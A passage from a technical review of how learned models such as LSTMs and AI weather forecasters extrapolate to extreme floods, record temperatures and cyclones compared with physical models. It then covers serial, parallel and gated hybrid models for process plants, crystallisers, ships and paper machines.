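The usual learned model is an LSTM network that takes in a year of daily weather and fixed facts about the catchment, such as its soil and vegetation. Many of the physical models are "conceptual" models, which treat the catchment as a few connected buckets that fill with rain and meltwater and drain at fitted rates. These models conserve water, but their drainage rules are rough approximations.

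*Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame and colleagues, 2022) compared an LSTM with a conceptual model and with the US National Water Model, which represents the physical processes in more detail. The LSTM remained relatively accurate on extreme floods, even when its training data contained none. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result less favourably, reporting that the LSTM beat one of these models on the most extreme events and was slightly worse than the other.

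Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, ran a similar test on 531 US catchments. For each catchment, they estimated the flow that the river exceeds about once in five years. They trained on years that stayed below this level and tested on years that exceeded it, with a one-year buffer between them. This gave 9,489 years for training and 3,429 for testing.

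The study compared three models: a single LSTM for all the catchments, the HBV bucket model calibrated separately for each catchment, and a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 HBV models. Over the whole test period, the median accuracy scores were 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

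The LSTM was also slightly better on floods that occur once in 5 to 25 years. On rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equally accurate, and the differences between them were smaller than those between random seeds. On floods rarer than once in 100 years, HBV performed similarly too, but none of the models was good, with typical errors close to 60% of the peak flow.

### Why an LSTM network has a ceiling

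The similar averages hide a difference in how the models fail. An LSTM carries information from day to day in internal memories called cell states. Before the network uses a cell state c, it passes it through the tanh function and multiplies the result by a gate o:

h = o · tanh(c).

The gate is between 0 and 1, and tanh is between −1 and 1. So h also stays between −1 and 1, however large c becomes. In the usual design, the predicted flow is a weighted sum of n such values,

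Q = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

and therefore

Q < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|.

The weights don't change after training, so the right-hand side is a fixed upper limit on the model's output, however much rain falls. An engineer can calculate this limit from the weights before using the model.

In the test by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the network could not predict more than 83.9 millimetres a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9. In a group of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten with the largest errors had floods above that limit. HBV and the hybrid have no such limit, because their model buckets can hold any amount of water and must eventually release what doesn't evaporate.

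Withholding the large floods probably made this ceiling lower than it would be in practice. Baste and colleagues kept large floods in the training data when they trained five LSTM networks on 196 Swiss catchments, including one whose stream reached 183 millimetres a day in August 2005. The average ceiling was still only 73 millimetres a day, and 66 days in the training data exceeded it.

They then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with the amounts expected in storms that occur once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the networks predicted was 60 millimetres a day, even when the rain rose to an unrealistic 1,000 millimetres a day for several days. The table shows the results, in millimetres a day, when they enlarged the network and added data from the United States.

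| LSTM | Ceiling from the weights | Highest prediction in tests | Highest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cell states, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cell states, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cell states, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The networks didn't reach even the ceilings set by their own weights. In one-day storms, only about half to three-quarters of the cell states were close to their limit, and heavier rain barely changed that share. Baste and colleagues found that other gates had blocked most of the extra information before it could enter the cell states. The ceiling is easy to calculate from the weights, but it overestimates what the network can output, so an engineer has to run extreme inputs through the model to find the practical limit.

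In the three catchments with the highest flows, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by 6%, while that of a hybrid of the same type as in the US test rose by 51%. Hydrologists expect the flow to rise by a larger percentage than the rain because saturated ground absorbs less water, so the hybrid's response is more plausible. But the storms were artificial, so there are no measured floods to check the hybrid's numbers against. With the real rain on the same 201 days, the LSTM was slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.08 millimetres a day compared with the hybrid's 1.22.

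Baste and colleagues suspect that training causes much of the problem. Days above 73 millimetres made up about 0.01% of the data, so a network could fit them badly and still have a low average error. Giving high flows more weight in training improves the model's predictions of peaks but makes it less accurate overall.

This failure is silent because a prediction of 60 millimetres a day is high but believable, and a reader can't tell from it that the network is unable to predict anything higher.

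### Rain that the gauges missed

Conserving water can also be a disadvantage. In two Oregon catchments, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found large floods in which more water flowed out than the recorded rainfall had supplied. One possible cause is that the rainfall data were too low, which is common in extreme storms because gauges fail or the rain falls between them. A model that conserves mass can't produce water that never appeared in its input, so it must underestimate such a flood.

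An LSTM has no such constraint. If the rainfall data are regularly too low in large storms, it can learn to predict more flow than those data seem to allow. This may help explain why Frame and colleagues found that adding a mass balance to their LSTM made it less accurate on extreme events. But the LSTM has this advantage only if the bias is the same as in its training data, so a gauge that breaks in a new way would cause errors in both kinds of model.

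Melting snow could also explain the two Oregon floods. The water could have fallen weeks earlier and stayed on the ground as snow. HBV includes a snow store but didn't reproduce the floods, so if snowmelt caused them, the fault would be in HBV's equations.

In two other catchments, enough rain fell but HBV and the hybrid still predicted too little flow. Both models pass all water through slowly draining buckets and have no fast route across the surface. This omission matters most in dry regions with short, intense storms. The hybrid's LSTM could adjust how quickly water moved on to the other buckets, but during intense storms this parameter reached its permitted limit.

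### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares one physical model with three learned ones. The physical model, HRES, solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere and is the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

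Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these records are not independent events.

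Over all land and all days, the learned models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But HRES had the smallest error for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). Its advantage was largest at short lead times and smaller beyond five days.

The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. The learned models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

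The pattern was the same in 2018, in different seasons and in most climate zones. It also appeared when HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather intended for daily forecasting were all scored against ECMWF's analysis, its best estimate of the current weather. That version of GraphCast had even trained on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

### Averages and selected events

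Later studies questioned whether the errors show a cap at all. Many learned weather models train on squared error. For an uncertain temperature Y and a forecast a, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)².

It is smallest when a equals the average of Y. A model trained this way therefore learns to predict the average of the outcomes that could follow from the present weather, even if that average is unlikely to occur. HRES instead calculates one possible outcome.

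Suppose the temperature two days from now is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest average error is 38 °C, which is below the record even though there is a 16% chance of breaking it.

Suppose someone scores this forecast only on the days that broke the record. Those days average about 41 °C, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low. On days above 42 °C, it is 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin over the record, even though the forecast is ideal and has no cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond the record*, but add that it needs some qualification when a study combines many different weather situations.

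Scoring only the extreme days also rewards exaggeration. A constant forecast of 41 °C would have a typical error of 0.9 degrees on the record days but would be 3 degrees too high on average overall. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To account for it, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES and GraphCast on the cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

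The averaging and selection effects explain why the learned models forecast too few records and why their errors grew with the margin, but they don't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors. Suppose a physical run is one random outcome from the same distribution, with an average of 38 °C. It would forecast a record on 16% of days, but those days would match the real record days only by chance. On the real record days its forecasts would still average 38 °C, and its root-mean-square error would be 3.8 degrees, compared with 3.2 for a forecast of 38 °C every day.

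HRES must have some other advantage if it beats the average forecast on records. It may contain more information about the coming weather, exaggerate extremes, or benefit from the data it is scored against. The last possibility matters because the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against ECMWF's analysis and the learned models against ERA5.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the information in the forecasts separately from the other effects. They used the same statistical method to turn each single-valued forecast into a probability distribution. The method assumes only that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes, so it can correct a model that consistently damps its extremes. They scored the distributions on all days, emphasizing values beyond past records.

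After this correction, GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable, kind of record and lead time tested. The comparison covered temperature, wind, pressure and rain in 2020. But the method fitted its correction to the same 2020 data used for scoring, so the result shows potential accuracy rather than what a forecaster could have achieved at the time. Biegert and colleagues also report a parallel study of records in 2022, in which all the models had the same starting data and reference. In that study, HRES was best at short lead times even after the correction, but not consistently at longer ones. This suggests that part of its early advantage in the first study was real.

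### Ensembles on record heat

Weather services avoid much of this difficulty by using ensembles, which are sets of forecasts, called members, that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, and they are trained to predict the distribution of outcomes well instead of the average.

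Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physical ensemble. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, from 12 hours to 5 days ahead, and used ECMWF's analysis as the truth. They counted a value as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. Zhang and colleagues used the same definition, but without the time of day.

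They scored the forecast probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 when the record falls and 0.04 when it stands. Because the average includes both kinds of day, exaggeration doesn't pay.

The table gives the main results, and its last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. A ratio above 1 in the last column means more records occurred than the ensemble's probabilities implied.

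| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score | Observed records / forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, as calculated | 39–45% | baseline | 1.48 |
| Physical, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

When a record temperature is above every member of an ensemble, the result is close to a silent failure, because nothing in the forecast showed that such a temperature was possible. For London on 19 July 2022, every member of the physical ensemble was below the actual temperature both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The members were closer together at 12 hours, so the forecast looked more certain but was still too low. The learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, kept a substantial probability near the actual temperature.

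The percentages in the first column exaggerate the fault somewhat because they, too, count only record-breaking days, and even a perfect ensemble would miss more of those than of ordinary days. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, and it also favours the learned models.

The second row of the table shows how much a simple correction can do. ECMWF's raw ensemble is often biased near the ground, and its members are too similar to each other. Wessel and colleagues corrected it with the formulas

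new mean = a + b m + a seasonal term,

new variance = γ + δ s²,

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the members. They fitted the coefficients for each grid cell and lead time to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. This brought the share of missed records down to the level of the learned ensembles. It went too far in the other direction, though, since the corrected ensemble forecast more records than occurred, and its Brier score remained worse than theirs.

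Many weather services already correct their forecasts in a similar way, so the corrected ensemble is closer to what the public receives. The learned models still outperform it, but by much less than the 39–45% figure suggests.

### The choice of truth

No data set contains the true temperature everywhere. ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis are both estimates, and they differ on which records were broken. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. Many of the others were on nearby days or in neighbouring cells.

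The choice of reference data can change which model wins, because the learned models had picked up the peculiarities of their training data. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, which were further trained on ECMWF's analyses, clearly beat the physical ensemble when those analyses were used as the truth. Against ERA5, the three were much closer, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time. A version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, was trained only on ERA5. In a test on 2020 data, it did worst against the analysis but beat the physical ensemble against ERA5.

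Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more neutral test, although both data sets also use these measurements. The learned ensembles again did better than the physical one, but by a smaller margin. Between 50 and 52% of station records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

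Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a coarser grid and varied the reference data used to score the forecasts. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES was the most accurate when the same forecasts of the same events were scored against ECMWF's analysis. The original ranking therefore does not establish that learned models can't extrapolate for temperature.

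On observed wind records, however, HRES had a smaller error than the learned models at every lead time and with every combination of references. The reference data are therefore a less likely explanation for the learned models' weakness in predicting the strength of extreme wind, though averaging could still contribute.

### Cold and wind records in ensembles

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. They scored the forecasts by comparing the predicted probability of exceeding each value beyond the previous record with what happened, then adding up the squared differences. Like the Brier score, this score includes days when no record was broken, but it also accounts for how far the forecast and the weather went past the record.

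When scored against ERA5, all four learned models beat the physical ensemble on temperature. Their scores two days ahead were 18–34% better for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, those leads shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the models scored 16–19% better than the ensemble, but the smallest, GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse.

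They then raised the threshold past the old record, in steps based on how much local extremes normally vary from year to year. At two standard deviations past the record, the learned models' advantage in two-day heat forecasts grew to 55–62%. Two of the three better models lost their advantage in ten-day wind forecasts at that threshold.

Only 28 cases in the whole year exceeded the old heat record by that much. Most of the large improvement for heat came from days without such extremes, because the physical ensemble had forecast them about eight times too often. Even when the threshold is the old record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days without a record. On days when a heat record did fall, its forecast distribution was about 3% less accurate than the physical ensemble's.

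The two October studies agree that learned ensembles give better probabilities of record heat, but they differ on how the physical ensemble erred. It forecast too few records when judged against ECMWF's analysis, but far too much of the most extreme heat when judged against ERA5. The studies' different thresholds and grids may explain part of this difference. The evidence of skill on the extreme days themselves is clearer for cold, where all four learned models were more accurate than the physical ensemble when temperatures fell far below the old record.

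### Tropical cyclones

A local temperature record may not be new to a global model, because similar conditions may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. A stricter test removes a whole class of events from training. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues withheld strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. According to Zhang and colleagues, FourCastNet forecasts such cyclones much better when its training data include them. Training on weaker storms was therefore not an adequate substitute, at least for this model.

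In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer learned ensembles with their normal training data. Their evaluation covered 178 cyclones, 53 of them from 2025. For the 2025 storms, they compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with GenCast and with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2.

FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physical ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 cyclones with enough data to compare, and GenCast did so in 78%. The score leaves out ensemble members in which the tracking software found no matching storm. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the software found the storm in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of the physical ensemble's.

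Both learned models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis. The error may come partly from the training data, ERA5, which itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The learned models' winds remained close to ERA5's even after further training on the stronger winds in the analysis.

Yet the learned models kept a realistic relationship between wind and pressure. In a cyclone, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. A forecast in which the whole storm is too weak might therefore pass a consistency check on wind and pressure.

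### What carries over to plants

The averaging effect applies to soft sensors too, because many of them train on squared error. Suppose an impurity has a limit of 40 units and, for a given set of readings, it averages 38 with a standard deviation of 2. The soft sensor's estimate of 38 is within the limit, but there is a 16% chance that the product exceeds it. An alarm based on that probability would be more useful than one based on the estimate. Engineers who check a soft sensor only against the worst laboratory results will find that it underestimates them, even if its estimates are as accurate as the readings allow.

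The ceiling on an LSTM's predictions also applies to processes other than river flow, because it comes from the structure of the network. A team that uses an LSTM can calculate this ceiling and compare it with the highest value the process could reach.

The success of learned weather models on record heat is harder to transfer to a plant. These models train on about four decades of global weather, so a record in one place may be unremarkable in another. Zhang and colleagues mention the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast forecast well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. A plant often has data from only one unit under one control policy. A company with many similar units may get some of the same benefit by combining their data, as Grimstad and colleagues did with oil wells. A new catalyst or a change of equipment could still put every unit outside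 the range of the training data at once.

Statistical correction also needs many true values. The correction of the physical ensemble used two years of forecasts, or about 730 for each place and lead time. A plant with one laboratory result per eight-hour shift would collect that many in eight months, but an oil well with one flow test a month would need 60 years.

The weather comparisons provide the least evidence about sensor faults because most learned weather models start from an analysis. To produce that analysis, a physical system has already compared the observations with its own short forecast and screened out many bad ones. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are only now emerging. A soft sensor usually takes its readings straight from the plant's instruments, so it lacks this protection unless engineers add it, for example with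 a mass balance.

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) tested how the model handles bad starting data by adding random errors to all 73 input variables at every point on the globe. With errors of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation, the model still predicted the hurricane's path well, and even at 50% the path had roughly the right direction. But when the errors also had a shared bias, which can't cancel out between neighbouring points as independent errors can, the forecast became nonsensical within a few steps.

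The biases in this test were very large. The smallest was 2% of each variable's average, which shifts sea-level air pressure by about 20 hectopascals everywhere on Earth. The test also covered only one model and one hurricane, and it doesn't show how the model would respond to a single drifting instrument.

In a second experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues replaced the starting data with random numbers. After a few steps, the model produced smooth, coherent weather maps. An operator who saw only those maps would have had little reason to suspect that the input was random.

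## Hybrid models that keep physical equations at prediction time

How much the physical equations help a hybrid in a new operating state depends on where the hybrid uses its learned part. In the flood tests, the learned part only set the parameters of a physical model, so the hybrid kept both the strengths and the flaws of that model's equations.

### Four ways to combine the parts

In the formulas below, x stands for the readings, g for the physical equations and f for the learned part.

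In a *serial* hybrid, y = g(x, f(x)). The learned part supplies a quantity that the equations need but don't determine, such as a reaction rate. Psichogios and Ungar described this form in 1992, and Kahrs and Marquardt used it to model a glycol plant.

In a *parallel* hybrid, the physical model g makes a complete prediction and the learned part f adds a correction, so y = g(x) + f(x). Engineers train f on the physical model's residuals.

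In a *physics-as-input* hybrid, y = f(x, g(x)), where g is the physical model and f is a learned model. The learned model takes the physical prediction as an extra input and produces the final answer.

In a *hard-constraint* hybrid, engineers build a physical rule into the structure of the learned model, so that no choice of weights can break it. For the tank, the formula

T = 20 + 60 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

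always gives a temperature between those of the cold and hot inlets. Turner and Guiver's network, which guarantees the sign of the gain, works on the same principle. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, contrast such rules with soft constraints, which only steer the training.

Names for these hybrid forms vary. *On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles* (Mukherjee, Giridhar and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses "series" for both the serial and the physics-as-input forms, and adds an integrated form in which information flows both ways.

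### One decision tree in each position

The tank that loses 0.7 kilowatts to the room shows how much the position matters. Suppose the engineer knows that the tank loses heat, but not how much. With a loss of P kilowatts, the energy balance is

T = (80 F1 + 20 F2) / (F1 + F2) − 14.3 P / (F1 + F2).

In the serial hybrid, a decision tree supplies P. In the parallel hybrid, the tree corrects the output of the balance without heat loss. In the physics-as-input hybrid, the tree takes the output of that balance as an input and returns a temperature. Each tree trains on the technician's usual records, which cover hot flows of 8 to 12 litres a minute and cold flows near 10. For now, the records contain no measurement error.

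| Model | Hot flow 40, cold flow 10 | Both flows 1 | Hot meter stuck at 10, real flow 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 67.8 °C | 45.0 °C | 52.3 °C |
| Energy balance without heat loss | 68.0 °C | 50.0 °C | 50.0 °C |
| Tree alone | about 52 °C | about 46 °C | 49.5 °C |
| Serial | 67.8 °C | 45.0 °C | 49.5 °C |
| Parallel | 67.5 °C | 49.4 °C | 49.5 °C |
| Physics as input | about 52 °C | 49.5 °C | 49.5 °C |

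The serial hybrid is exact in both new states because the heat loss is 0.7 kilowatts everywhere, and the balance converts that loss into the correct temperature drop at each flow. The parallel hybrid learns only that the balance's prediction is about half a degree too high, which is true at the usual flows. At the low flow, the prediction is 5 degrees too high.

In the physics-as-input hybrid, the balance correctly calculates 68 °C and passes it to the tree, but the tree's highest leaf is about 52 °C, so it cannot predict anything higher. A linear model in its place would subtract about half a degree from the balance's result and predict well.

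A hard constraint would not change the tree's outputs, which are always between 20 and 80 °C. The regression line predicts 95 °C at a hot flow of 40, and capping it at 80 °C would make it 12 degrees too high instead of 27. But the cap would also make the error harder to notice, because a check for impossible temperatures would reject 95 °C and accept 80 °C.

Every model in the table fails when the meter sticks. All the parts use its reading of 10 litres a minute, so no arrangement of them can recover the missing 2 litres a minute.

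### When the correction itself extrapolates

The serial hybrid's score is perfect partly because the records contain no errors. Suppose the technician's thermometer has a typical error of 0.3 °C and there are 20 records. Each record then gives the heat loss with an error of about 0.4 kilowatts, more than half of the loss. Averaging all 20 reduces this to about 0.09 kilowatts. With both flows at 1, that causes an error of 0.7 °C, which is still much smaller than the error from ignoring the loss.

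Suppose the engineer lets the heat loss vary linearly with the hot flow, in case it isn't constant. The records determine the slope only to within about 0.08 kilowatts per litre a minute. A flow of 1 litre a minute is 9 below the middle of the records, so the uncertainty in the heat loss grows to about 0.7 kilowatts there. The typical temperature error is then 5 °C, as large as the error from leaving the heat loss out. Within the range of the records, the versions with constant and varying heat loss would be almost impossible to tell apart.

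An engineer can limit this damage by choosing a learned part whose output stays constant or returns to zero away from its training data. A tree's output stays constant. The output of a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero returns to zero, leaving only the physical model's prediction. Constant output makes a tree inaccurate in a new state when it predicts on its own, but it is an advantage when the tree only corrects a physical model.

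Another option is to cap the parallel correction. With a cap of 0.6 °C, the largest correction in the records, the hybrid can never be more than 0.6 °C worse than the balance alone. However, the capped correction can't supply the 5 °C required at low flow. Physical knowledge can also narrow the range. For example, the heat loss can't be negative while the tank is warmer than the room.

### Seven batches of citric acid

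*Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) compares simple and flexible learned parts in hybrid models of a real crystalliser at the Technical University of Denmark. The crystalliser boils water off 150 to 200 kilograms of citric acid solution under vacuum until crystals form. Operators keep adjusting the steam, vacuum and stirring to prevent foaming, so no two batches follow the same path.

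The physical model has a mass balance and an energy balance:

dm/dt = −r, with r = k [x p_sat(T) − p],

dT/dt = (Q − r ΔH) / (m C), with Q = UA (T_steam − T).

Here m is the mass in the tank, r the evaporation rate, x the molar fraction of water, p_sat the vapour pressure of water and p the pressure in the vessel. Q is the heat from the steam, ΔH the heat needed to evaporate the water and C the heat capacity.

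All the hybrids were serial. Some multiplied r and Q by learned factors that depended on T and x, either linearly or through a small neural network. Others replaced r and Q with a network, or replaced the vapour-pressure and steam-temperature relations with polynomials.

The team had data from seven batches. For each batch, they chose the settings and trained the model on the other six, then predicted that batch from its starting conditions. The error in the table combines temperature and mass and is roughly a percentage of their typical values. The last column gives the R² for temperature, where 1 is perfect.

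| Model | Training error | Error on withheld batches | R², training → withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical only | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 | 0.17 → 0.13 |
| Linear factors | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Neural factors | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
| Network replaces r and Q | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 | 0.98 → 0.27 |
| Polynomial relations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 | 0.43 → below 0 |

The model with the best training error explained almost all of the temperature variation in its training batches but about a quarter of it in the others. The 0.39 gap between the linear and neural factors is less certain, because it is small compared with the spread across only seven batches. The spread is more informative, because the neural factors worked well in some batches and very badly in others, while the linear factors' errors stayed close to their average.

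The polynomials did worst even though they are much simpler than a network. Villumsen and colleagues attribute this to the polynomials' position in the model, since small fitting errors can grow when they pass through nonlinear relations. A version that learned only the heat input and left the evaporation equation unchanged did about as well as the neural factors.

The extra accuracy helped only slightly in practice. Operators need to know when crystals will form, and the linear hybrid predicted this with a typical error of 6.7 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the physical model. Both predictions relied on an estimate, fitted to the training batches, of how far past saturation the solution goes before it crystallises. That estimate appears to have been wrong for one batch, which crystallised later and at a lower temperature. The balances could not prevent such an error, because the estimate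 was not part of them.

### A ship beyond its usual speed

A parallel hybrid can look worse than a learned model on an ordinary test and still be the better choice in a new state. Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, estimated the engine power that a ship needs at a given speed, loading and wind. Their physical part is a curve from the ship's sea trials in calm water,

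P = c Vⁿ,

where V is the speed through the water and n is usually close to 3. They fitted one curve for the empty ship and one for the loaded ship, and interpolated between them. A learned part then added the effect of everything else.

They randomly split about 40,000 records from five months at sea. The table gives the mean absolute error on the test records, in kilowatts.

| Learned part | Without the physical curve | With it | Change |
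|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 122 | 149 | +22% |
| Neural network | 163 | 219 | +35% |
| Neural network trained with a physics penalty | 144 | 171 | +19% |

The hybrids were less accurate in all three comparisons, though Bourchas and Papalambrou consider the differences small, at well under 1% of the ship's maximum power. They also plotted the predictions from 8 to 17 knots, including speeds with no training data. The standalone XGBoost model's curve often flattened out at high speeds, and the ordinary network predicted too much power, while the hybrids' curves kept rising smoothly.

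Keeping the physical curve can greatly reduce the error outside the recorded range. Suppose a ship's records end at 14 knots, power grows with the cube of speed, and a fouled hull adds 10% at every speed. The ship needs 79% more power at 17 knots than at 14, so a tree ensemble that stays at its 14-knot value is 44% too low. If the same ensemble only corrects the physical curve, it adds the same number of kilowatts at 17 knots as at 14, and the hybrid is 4% too low. Multiplying the curve by 1.1 would give exactly the right value, so the form of the correction matters here too.

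The study doesn't measure this gain, however, because it had no power readings at the highest speeds. The plots show that the hybrids' curves are more plausible, but not how accurate they are. As with the refinery data, the random split probably also makes the models without the curve look better than they are.

### A gate between two complete models

Instead of adding a correction, a parallel hybrid can also take a weighted average of two complete predictions:

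y = w y_physical + (1 − w) y_learned.

*Hybrid soft sensor modeling for the wire section in tissue manufacturing* (Othen, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this form to estimate the weight of tissue paper per square metre. A scanner measures it only at the end of the machine, 20 to 30 seconds after the sheet forms, when up to a kilometre of paper has already gone past.

The physical part is a mass balance on the fibres, and the learned part is a neural network that takes the last three and a half hours of data as input. A second network, the gate, sets w from the current readings and the recent errors of both models. The team had seven months of factory data and tested the models on the last 20%.

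| Model | Root-mean-square error (g/m²) |
|---|---|
| Physical | 3.51 |
| Learned | 2.58 |
| Fixed weight | 2.55 |
| Weight from recent errors, by formula | 2.47 |
| Weight from the gate | 2.12 |

The paper's abstract gives larger errors for the separate models, 4.72 and 2.68, but the same 2.12 for the hybrid.

With a fixed weight, adding the physics improved the learned model by only 1%. Most of the gain came with the gate, which also uses the two models' recent errors, information that neither model has. The gate's last layer doesn't restrict w to values between 0 and 1, so the combined prediction can fall outside the range between the two models' predictions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting recent errors rather than from the mass balance. A test with a gate but no physical model would have separated the two effects.

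A gate also adapts slowly to a new state. At the tank's usual flows, the tree is slightly more accurate than the balance that omits heat loss, so a gate trained there would rely almost entirely on the tree. If the hot flow then rose to 40, the hybrid would predict about 52 °C until a measurement showed the error. That delay is short with a scanner at the end of the machine, but it can last a whole shift if the only measurement comes from the laboratory.

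### Choosing the structure automatically

Engineers usually choose the structure of a hybrid from experience. Mukherjee and colleagues automated the choice. Their method treats each possible flow of information between the physical and learned parts as a switch, and searches for the combination with the lowest score

AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1).

L measures how well the model fits the n training samples, and k is the number of fitted parameters, so the score rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The method adds inputs one at a time and abandons a branch as soon as the score stops improving. It can also use different structures for different outputs.

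The first test was a simulated reactor that breaks down acetone. The physical model assumed a constant reaction rate coefficient, but in the simulation it rose steeply with temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, a 10-kelvin increase raises it by about 40%. The method tried 29 candidates and selected a physics-as-input model followed by a parallel correction. On the training data, this cut the error in the outlet temperature from 150 to 6.4 kelvin.

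On later data, the temperature error was 19 kelvin, almost twice the team's limit of 10, and the errors for two of the three concentrations also exceeded their limits. The later data came from the same input ranges as the training data, so the test didn't require extrapolation.

The missing physics was a reaction rate, which a serial hybrid is designed to supply. Yet in the first stage of the search, the two serial candidates had temperature errors of 144 and 311 kelvin, about the same as the physical model alone or worse. Their learned part used only inlet conditions, whereas the true rate depends on the temperature inside the reactor. In the second stage, the serial candidates used estimates of the outlet temperature, and their errors were 87 and 94 kelvin. The better inputs may explain part of that improvement, although these candidates had only two outputs to fit instead of four. Both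 were still far less accurate than the parallel correction that the method selected.

AICc rewards a close fit to the training data and penalises extra parameters, so a physics-as-input model can score well and still lose the benefit of its equations in a new operating state. A team that cares about new states could instead compare structures on whole operating periods withheld from training, as Villumsen and colleagues did with batches.

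The method was more convincing at deciding where a learned part is unnecessary. In the steam superheater of a working gas-fired power plant, the physical model already predicted six of eight temperatures to within a root-mean-square error of 5 °C. The method left those six predictions unchanged and added a small network for the other two, cutting their errors from 12.7 and 8.2 °C to 2.1 and 1.5 °C. But these averages hid large errors during rapid changes. When the team also required that no single error exceed 10 °C, the best structure it found met both limits for only three of the eight temperatures.

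### What happens when a sensor breaks

None of the tests on the crystalliser, the ship, the tissue machine, the acetone reactor or the superheater included a broken sensor. Othen and colleagues leave that question to future work. Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies that combine physics with machine learning to monitor machine health. They found consistent gains in predictive performance, but not enough evidence for some other claimed benefits.

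There is little reason to expect a hybrid to withstand faults just because it contains physics. In the parallel form, its sensitivity to a reading is the sum of the two parts' sensitivities:

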